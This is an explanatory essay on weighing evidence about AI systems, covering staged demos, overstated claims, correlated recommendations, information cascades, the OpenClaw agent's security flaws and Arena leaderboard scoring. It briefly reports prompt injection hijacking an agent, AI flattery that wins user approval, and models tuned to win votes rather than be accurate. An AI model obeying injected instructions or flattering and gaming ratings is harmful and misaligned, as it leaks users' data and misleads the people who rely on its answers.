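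Viewers can also be wrong to suspect a fake. The Chinese carmaker XPeng's humanoid robot IRON walked so gracefully at its unveiling in November 2025 that many people online insisted a woman was inside, as City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* (2025) reports. XPeng's chief executive released footage of the machinery under the skin. An engineer also cut the robot open to show that no one was inside, according to Gordon (2025), Fortune's Asia editor.

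Companies still commonly control robots remotely in public demonstrations, often for the good reason that it helps them collect training data. In October 2026 the carmaker Faraday Future took an $89,000 humanoid robot to a park in New York, where a remote operator controlled it as it met visitors and developers gathered data. IBTimes UK covered the event under the headline *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026), which mentions AI but not the operator.

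Robot makers often don't tell viewers whether a person is controlling the robot. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the little-known website Token Runner, checked ten videos by six makers on 28 October. Three videos, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one was partly labelled, and five gave no indication. The site could not check the tenth. A missing label is weak evidence of a hidden operator, since makers can be inconsistent. Unitree, for example, labels some of its clips "Fully Autonomous" and not others.

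### A true result with too large a claim

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website listing which are open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for existing work on them. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

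Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and the site listed the problems as open because Bloom did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

The argument almost obscured a useful result. Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question in different vocabulary is hard, and a specialist who maintains a list of open problems had missed ten such papers. In correcting Weil's exaggerated post, Olson (2025) made the model look worse than it was. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* claimed that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own, which is hard to reconcile with Bloom's account that it found references.

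The belief that AI could not do original mathematics was soon badly out of date. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

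This release also came with the number of problems attempted, which demonstrations usually leave out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. Its 372 results therefore represent progress on roughly 9% of them. Without the total, readers could not have judged whether the success rate was high or low.

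A discredited demonstration is evidence about one system at one time, and about how carefully the people behind it describe their results. It is a good reason to check the company's next claim, but little reason to think its next system will fail. Tesla's 2016 video is poor evidence about the company's 2026 cars, and crash records are a much better guide to them.

### Why the claim travels further than the correction

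Business Insider found that a post about Gemini by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, drew more than 7 million views on X, while the note that Google had reduced delays and shortened answers appeared only in the YouTube video's description. Even a popular correction can miss most of the people who need it. If 7 million people see a claim and a correction reaches 1 million people, half of whom saw the claim, then 6.5 million people have seen the claim but not the correction. Some of those who see the correction will still be influenced by the claim, as people are by retracted stories.

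In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving some 3 million people, on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from human choices. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average.

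Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty explains much of why false stories spread more widely. False stories differed more from what users had recently seen, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. A robot that chats like a person is likewise more novel than the news that a person was controlling it.

The study is only a rough guide to AI clips. It compared false stories with unrelated true ones and did not measure how far a claim spreads compared with its own correction. It used stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, although the researchers found similar patterns in a further sample that no fact-checker had covered. A misleading clip often uses real footage to give a false impression, so neither "true" nor "false" describes it well. Twitter before 2018 also worked differently from feeds in which an algorithm picks short videos from strangers.

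Novelty can also help a correction spread. "The robots were puppets" is a good story, and so is a mathematician scolding OpenAI. People who hear only the correction may trust the next system too little.

### What a few minutes of video can change

Most people watch a clip with someone's description attached, and experiments suggest that the description affects beliefs more than behaviour. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes long, about the large language models behind chatbots. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions.

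In November 2024, 470 American adults without a background in computing watched one of the videos or none. They then rated how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or getting tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for thinking and feeling, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The increase remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them.

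Seeing a mind in the system did not make people trust its answers more. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). People who watched a video, whichever one it was, were also more confident in their ratings than people who watched none.

The researchers repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, who also answered eight hard two-option questions with advice from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised beliefs about mental capacities, but people in all four groups relied on Theta about equally, agreeing with it between 74% and 77% of the time.

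Participants agreed with Theta far too often. They accepted 71% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they got about 45% of questions right, slightly worse than chance. They agreed less often when Theta contradicted itself, accepting 62% of those answers overall and 57% if they had watched the machine video. A video that explains how a system works may therefore make people more alert to visible faults, but no video helped them with errors they could not see.

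These videos showed no feats, and Chen and colleagues measured their effects only once, right after viewing. A spectacular clip that people see repeatedly might affect reliance more. Using the system weakened the impression. People who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta rated its thinking abilities lower than people who only watched it.

### Checking a clip

The caveats are often public, in the video's description or in a technical post like Chen's, and looking for them takes a few minutes.

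| What to check | Grounds for doubt | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | One short success and no mention of attempts | Successes out of a stated number of tries, or a long unbroken run |
| Time | Cuts between request and response; a note that the makers shortened parts | One continuous shot with a label giving the playback speed |
| Inputs | A spoken request, but no record of what the system received | The full prompts, including hints and examples |
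| Control | No statement about who or what is steering | A plain statement that the robot is autonomous, for the whole clip |
| Preparation | The same room, route or objects in every video | Outsiders choose the place and the task |
| Claim | A post by an executive that goes further than the researchers' own wording | The view of a specialist who gains nothing from the result |
| Version | A prototype, or a model nobody outside the company can use | The version on sale today |

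The robotics blog Hizook has long called for labels of this kind. Its example is small drones flying in formation, which depend on cameras installed around the room. Most viewers will not know about the cameras, and a note in the corner of the screen would be enough to tell them.

An unimpressive video can pass more of these checks than a polished one. Gizmodo defended a 2026 clip of robots very slowly putting olive oil into a bag because the robots worked without remote control and with a person standing beside them. It dismissed videos of robots dancing or mixing cocktails as little more than "a sizzle reel".

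If the public can use the system, the quickest check is to repeat the demonstration ten times with a slightly different task and count the successes. Ten successes would suggest a success rate above about 74% on tasks of that kind, while three would suggest that the clip showed one of the system's better attempts.

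## Deciding how much many recommendations are worth

Someone who has no time to run ten trials can ask ten people who already use the system. If all ten recommend it, that may be strong evidence. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the ten recommendations are worth no more than one.

### Five reports, or one report five times

Suppose a newcomer thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad at a job, and each user's report is right 70% of the time. A favourable report is then about 2.33 times as likely if the system is good as if it is bad (0.7 ÷ 0.3). By Bayes's rule, each independent favourable report multiplies the odds that the system is good by that number. Five such reports turn even odds into about 69 to 1, a 98.6% chance that the system is good. If all five people are repeating one source, the chance is only 70%.

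People can give overlapping reports without talking to each other. Two office managers who use a chatbot only for emails will probably both praise it, but neither knows how it handles court decisions. Two users who can't recognise an invented citation will both miss it.

Most groups fall between full independence and pure repetition. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when reports are independent and 1 when they always agree. If every pair among n reports has the same correlation, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent reports:

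effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty reports with a correlation of 0.5 give 50 ÷ 25.5, or about two.

| Correlation between reports | 10 reports count as | 50 reports count as | 1 million reports count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many people recommend an AI system, their opinions count as at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Nobody knows the correlation among their own friends, and the formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no recommendations. Still, forty more opinions from the same office will usually add less than one from somebody in a different job.

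People can overrate advisers who share their blind spots. In an experiment described in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, said which held more, and then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Participants could tell good advisers from bad ones, even without being told the right answers, when the advisers' errors were unrelated to their own. They seem to have judged advisers by whether they agreed with them, especially when they felt sure of their own answers. This misled them when the advisers tended to make the same errors they did.

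If a person and an adviser are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes as the person will agree every time, despite being no more accurate. Chatbot users who rarely learn which answers were wrong are much like the participants who got no feedback, and may give the most credit to friends who miss the same errors they do.

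### How a crowd stops learning

Copying other people can be sensible for each person and still leave the whole crowd badly informed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how, using a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Anyone who finds the two choices equally attractive tosses a coin.

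Say that the private evidence is a quick trial of a chatbot, which points the right way 70% of the time.

1. The first person follows their own trial.
2. The second person can work out how the first trial went. If their own trial went the same way, they make the same choice. If it went the other way, the two trials cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. Suppose the third person sees two adoptions. That happens 59.5% of the time if the chatbot is good (0.7 × 0.85) and 19.5% of the time if it is bad (0.3 × 0.65), so the odds that it is good are about 3 to 1. If the third person's own trial went badly, the odds drop to 1.3 to 1, which is still a 57% chance that the chatbot is good. The third person therefore adopts it whatever their trial showed.
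4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted it anyway, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

This is an information cascade. A run of rejections can start one in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.04%.

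When the chatbot is good, the first two people start a cascade of adoption 59.5% of the time and a cascade of rejection 19.5% of the time. Otherwise the process begins again with the next two people. The crowd therefore ends up right about 75% of the time (0.595 ÷ 0.79), rejecting a quarter of good systems and adopting a quarter of bad ones. A million people deciding this way do only slightly better than one person alone, who is right 70% of the time. If eleven people tried the chatbot without seeing each other's choices and then voted, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

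*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone has evidence, there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A happens to choose first. The second person's evidence cancels the first's, which leaves the original 51%, so they also go to A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and does the same, and eventually all hundred are eating at A.

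If the second person had followed their own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after them. Banerjee calls the harm that copying does to later people a "herd externality". In his main model, where people look for one correct option among many, everyone might agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.

Well-informed leaders can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person copies them, and the crowd never knows more than that first person did. Later people would be better off if the first person knew slightly less than they do, because the second person would then use their own judgment. An office where everyone waits to see what the resident AI enthusiast picks could have this problem, even if the enthusiast does know the most.

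These results depend on people seeing others' choices but not the reasons for them. If people also described their trials, even those who followed the crowd would add evidence, and enough bad trials would eventually reverse the crowd's choice. So it helps to ask colleagues what happened when they used a system, as well as whether they use it.

### What a public test does to a cascade

A cascade can collapse quickly because it contains so little evidence. The ten-millionth adoption adds nothing to what the first few revealed.

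Suppose a million people have joined the cascade in the example, and a laboratory publishes an unfavourable test that is right 68% of the time, which makes it slightly less informative than one person's trial. The odds that the chatbot is good fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. Newcomers whose own trials go badly now think it is probably bad and don't adopt it, while those whose trials go well do, so newcomers' choices again give others information about the chatbot.

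Repeated tests help much more, because their evidence accumulates. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a crowd of 1,000 people, each with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, ends up in the correct cascade. Without public information, it does so 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release of equally good information, and to 98% with an average of ten.

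Weak test results can do harm if they come out before anyone has chosen, because the first people may follow the result instead of their own evidence, and later people then learn less from watching them. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that sketchy early reports about the benefits of oat bran set off a fad in this way. A highly informative test, however, is likely to help everyone.

They also cite a New Mexico village where none of 84 growers planted a new hybrid corn in 1945 but 60% did in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. The growers were right about the yield, but in 1949 only 3% planted the corn because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

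The model assumes that everyone sees the public information. Most people never read test results for AI systems, so a wrong cascade about a chatbot could last much longer than it would in the model.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Economists have tested the model many times. In the usual experiment, introduced by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt in 1997, the experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. Each participant privately sees one ball from that urn, hears the earlier guesses, and then announces a guess about which urn it is. Cascades form, but later than the model predicts, and participants often break short ones.

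Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. When players would have done better to follow others, most stuck to their own evidence. On average, they went against their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that players in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random. Other economists have questioned the method, so the exact figures are uncertain.

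In the chatbot example, the odds that the third person's bad trial is wrong are only 1.3 to 1, so an average player would reject the chatbot. If the third person had a good trial and adopted it, a fourth person who knew that the third had used their own judgment would face odds of about 3 to 1 in the chatbot's favor and would adopt it too. The cascade would start a step later and rest on one more person's evidence. Players who trust themselves too much lose money, but their choices give later players more information.

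Cascades may also be harder to break than the theory predicts. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) had players with weak evidence guess in sequence while a better-informed group watched. In theory, the better-informed players should always have followed their own evidence, but they often went along with long runs of identical guesses. In the version published in 2010, the researchers concluded from this that cascades were not fragile.

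These experiments leave out much of what matters with AI. Every player has some evidence and knows how reliable it is. Someone choosing a first chatbot usually has no evidence of their own, and may easily mistake a thousand copied opinions for a thousand independent ones.

### How much growth comes from imitation

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model in 1969 that companies still use to forecast sales of new products. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted a product does so in a given year is

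p + qF

Here F is the fraction of eventual adopters who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising, news and people's own curiosity, and q is the influence of other people's adoption. In 1990 Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann averaged 213 published estimates and got 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

At the start, when F is 0, all adoption comes from the first term. Once a quarter of eventual adopters have the product, the chance is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.25, or 12.5% a year. Imitation accounts for 9.5 of those 12.5 points, or about three quarters of new adoption. Once half of eventual adopters have the product, imitation accounts for 86%.

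If new users arrive mostly because others did, their arrival is weak evidence of quality. But the "imitation" term combines people copying each other with any other effect that grows with the number of users, such as falling prices, better software or employers expecting everyone to join in. It was similarly impossible to separate influence from similarity in Microsoft's logs. The averages also come from older products, and chatbots have spread much faster than those values would predict.

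### The same songs in eight worlds

A product has only one history, and nobody can rerun it to see whether something else might have won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories at once. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

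Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. These people were randomly divided among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see the counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

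Showing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, in all eight worlds of both versions. It also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

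Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with 2,930 people who differed considerably from the first group in background and taste, and got similar results.

Popularity therefore helped people avoid the worst songs but was a poor way to choose among the rest. An app store that ranks chatbots by downloads resembles the version of the experiment with the ranked list, and the top chatbot could be there partly because of an early lead. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media also play a part.

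A song's quality in this experiment meant only how much people liked it, and listeners could judge that in a few minutes. Download counts probably track the reliability of a chatbot's medical answers even less closely, because users miss many of the errors.

### What a billion users show

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users in total, presumably most of them on ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023.

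A weekly user count reflects continued use, so it is better evidence than a count of sign-ups or downloads. It is very hard to keep that many people using a product that visibly fails at what they want from it, so the figure is good evidence that ChatGPT is convenient and does something useful for most of its users. With so many users, rare faults also turn up sooner, which gives the company and outside researchers more to investigate.

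The figure is almost no guide to how often ChatGPT is right on any particular task. Suppose two chatbots differ only in how often they give the correct maximum dose of a medicine: one is right 99% of the time and the other 90%. Someone who asks about one dose a month and notices one error in five will catch a mistake from the worse chatbot about every four years on average. The two would have nearly the same number of users, although one gets doses wrong ten times as often.

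User numbers also combine many tasks and versions of the software. Even if every user counted as a favourable report on accuracy, a correlation of 0.01 between reports would make 1.2 billion of them equivalent to about 100 independent reports.

When many people use chatbots for a task and can see the results, a newcomer can reasonably start with a popular one. A popular chatbot needs the same checks as an obscure one if mistakes in the task stay hidden.

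### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a program that runs on a person's own computer and uses an AI model to do tasks for them, such as managing a calendar, summarising emails or running commands. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it quickly became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, and shops sold out of Mac mini computers as people bought them to run it.

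Much of the excitement centred on GitHub stars. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star is a kind of bookmark that anyone with an account can add without installing the program. *Don't get pinched*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, reports that OpenClaw gained over 20,000 stars in 24 hours. Steinberger announced on 30 January that the project had more than 100,000 stars and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week, as quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026). By May it had passed 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

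Security researchers were finding serious problems during the same week.

- MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes how a researcher reported on 25 January that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the public internet. Outsiders could use them to get at login credentials and run commands.
- By 31 January the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly exposed copies, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*.
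- One flaw allowed an attack if the user simply clicked a malicious link. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that it affected versions before 2026.1.29. If that number is a date, as it appears to be, people who installed the program at the start of the rush got a vulnerable version.
- People can add abilities to OpenClaw by installing "skills" written by strangers. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by the technology company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills for AI agents had at least one vulnerability.

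These figures, like the stars, need context. An exposed copy is one that an attacker could reach, not necessarily one that an attacker broke into. *Agents Unleashed* puts installations in the millions within days. If that is right, the 21,000 exposed copies would be about 1% of them or less, although some people surely installed it more than once.

In the January announcement, Steinberger warned that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the AI reads and then obeys. He later wrote on OpenClaw's blog that many people had called the program insecure and that "People used it anyway". Someone who saw only the program's star count would not have seen his warning. Users would also have had trouble noticing the problem themselves, because an assistant can leak a password and still sort the calendar correctly.

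Popularity eventually brought more testing. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and that the developers had fixed everything that needed action. The audit came about eight months after the rush. A few weeks earlier, version 2.0 had added a protected area for running untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

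People who followed the crowd in January were probably right that OpenClaw could do useful things, but many had no idea whether it was safe. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was struck by how many people adopted it despite the trouble of setting it up. Because setup takes effort, an installation is much better evidence of enthusiasm than a star is, but no better evidence of security.

### When a crowd is worth following

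Crowds can also judge well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Omer Tamuz and Welch, concludes that learning from others can pool information efficiently or block it completely. Such learning works best when users can see errors quickly and form their opinions independently.

Dictation software meets both conditions. People know what they said, and a wrong word appears on the screen within seconds. If twenty people in different jobs have each used a program for a month and like it, it almost certainly transcribes their speech well. The main risk is that their accents are too similar, so someone with a strong Glaswegian accent should give more weight to the two Glaswegians than to the other eighteen. By contrast, twenty happy users of software that translates into a language they can't read would know very little about its accuracy.

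A newcomer learns more from how much people use a system than from whether they use it. In a paper that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, the economist In Ho Lee showed that crowds generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small differences in their choices reveal what each person knows. For example, a colleague who gives a chatbot all her first drafts but none of her figures reveals far more than one who says only that she uses it.

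A few questions are enough to group recommendations by where they came from. Suppose ten people recommend an AI bookkeeping tool. Six heard about it on the same podcast and have never opened it, three work together and use it for the same invoices, and one is an accountant who checks its totals against the bank statements. If each group counts as one source that is right 70% of the time, there is a 93% chance that the tool is good, compared with 99.98% if all ten reports were separate. Even 93% is too high if the podcast host was repeating someone else's claim. The accountant's opinion is probably worth more than the other nine together.

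## Reading ratings, leaderboards and paid endorsements

Many people who can't question ten users look for a tally of thousands of opinions instead. A tally is only as reliable as the opinions in it, and AI companies pay for some of the praise people see online.

### From votes to a score

Arena is the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was called LMArena until early 2026. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and ignores votes cast once the names are shown. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors.

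Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for comparing things in pairs:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

| Lead in points | Odds that the leader wins a vote | Votes the leader wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51 |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64 |
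| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 |

A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. If model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, and B wins 64% against model C, then A is about 200 points above C. The scores then imply that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Giving each model a single score is an approximation, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that it fails for models that resemble each other.

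Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score is not a percentage of correct answers. If two chatbots both invent a court decision and a voter prefers one of the answers, the winner's score still goes up.

Small gaps between models mean very little. Distinguishing a 10-point lead from an even match would take roughly 4,600 votes between the two models. Rankings based on fixed tests have the same problem. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found that 391 of the 394 gaps they checked between neighbouring models on one such ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, lacked statistical support.

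### What voters reward

Chatbot Arena voters favour accurate answers, but they favour some other traits at least as much. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits were associated with winning. Factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, behind structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Acknowledging limits or uncertainty was associated with losing (−0.05), although users need it to know when to check an answer.

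Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that length was the dominant style factor. When they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time. But a longer answer may be more complete, so the adjustment can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding.

A French study shows how hard it is to separate presentation from capability. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 votes in 100. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking did not match outside tests of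 capability convincingly better than the raw one, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

Also, in Arena's own analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. These answers may have been better in other ways, since tone was not randomly assigned.

Experiments on flattery avoid that problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a "sycophantic" AI, one that affirms what the user already believes, 9% higher in quality and trusted its capability more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which compared several personas of an AI assistant, people trusted the objective persona less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26).

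Voters often can't tell which answer is right. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web and agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which weren't about facts. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained an error, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

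Some voters may not care much about accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users give it no weight, though the data are equally consistent with 10% mildly preferring less accurate answers. Users in the study also disagree about tables and emoji, so an average preference can be wrong for nearly half of them.

How well Arena's votes measure the quality of an answer depends on the task. They are direct evidence for a wedding toast, because a good toast is mostly one that people like. When the question is about a medicine dose, people may prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong.

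### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site under code names and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google, OpenAI and other large companies also received far more of the site's data than smaller developers, which could help them train models to suit Arena's voters.

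Picking the best of several versions' scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. A score based on 1,000 votes is typically off by about 11 points. A company that tests 27 identical models and publishes the best score will therefore overstate its model by about 22 points on average if each gets 1,000 votes, or about 13 if each gets 3,000. A demonstration video that shows only the best of sixty takes misleads in the same way.

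Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores' margins of error overlap. But this doesn't answer the objection, since a company that keeps its best score is exploiting chance differences.

Arena's reply was stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. Arena said the spread between versions in those simulations was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. My arithmetic for identical models gives about 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure seems much closer to the gain from luck alone. Arena also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March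 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as inflation. If the 27 versions really differ, the winner is the one voters like best, and Arena thinks it is good to help companies find it. But a company that repeatedly selects for votes may end up with a model that is good at winning votes without necessarily being better in other ways.

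Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that the public couldn't download, and it ranked second on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When they added the version people could download, it ranked around 32nd.

Both sides had a stake, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of its launch. Readers should know about these sales, but they don't prove bias, and Arena would lose customers if people stopped believing its rankings.

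Arena later made several changes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The next day, Arena began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Since May 2026 it has also corrected some scores for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

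The central complaint still applies. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can still test several unreleased versions, and only they receive the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of versions and for the permanent publication of every score. Readers still can't find out how many versions a company tried. Voters may also manipulate the rankings, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even an impartial site is vulnerable to strategic voting as long as it relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

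### One arbitrary upvote

Arena's voters can't see how others voted on the same answers, but most rating sites show people earlier ratings before they add their own. An experiment on a news site measured the effect of seeing those ratings.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some comments on a website one artificial upvote and others one artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

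The artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes didn't have the opposite effect, because other users corrected them. On a site like this, undeserved early praise therefore lasts longer than undeserved early criticism.

The effect varied by topic and was measured on comments, not products, so the 25% shouldn't be applied to app store ratings. But a few friends of the developer rating an AI app on its first day would be enough to set off the same process. The average could then be too high even if everyone who rates the app later is honest, because their opinions are correlated in the sense described in the previous section.

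### Praise that somebody bought

AI companies also pay for praise that looks like word of mouth. Forgash (2025) reported for Bloomberg that Microsoft had recruited popular influencers, including Alix Earle, to promote its Copilot chatbot to young people. Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, wrote that the two companies were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months. That figure comes from a CNBC report, which attributed it to one unnamed person, according to Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*.

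These videos usually show the creator using the product for real work, so they are demonstrations with a paid presenter. If the contract would lead the creator to praise a bad system as much as a good one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the video is no evidence of reliability, even if the creator sincerely likes the product.

A paid endorsement would be slightly better evidence that a product is good if creators turned down bad products. If they accepted 90% of offers for good products and 60% for bad ones, an offer would be 1.5 times as likely to lead to an endorsement when the product was good. Some creators refuse AI deals, but one told reporters he couldn't support something that would make it harder for people to earn a living. That reason applies equally to accurate and inaccurate systems.

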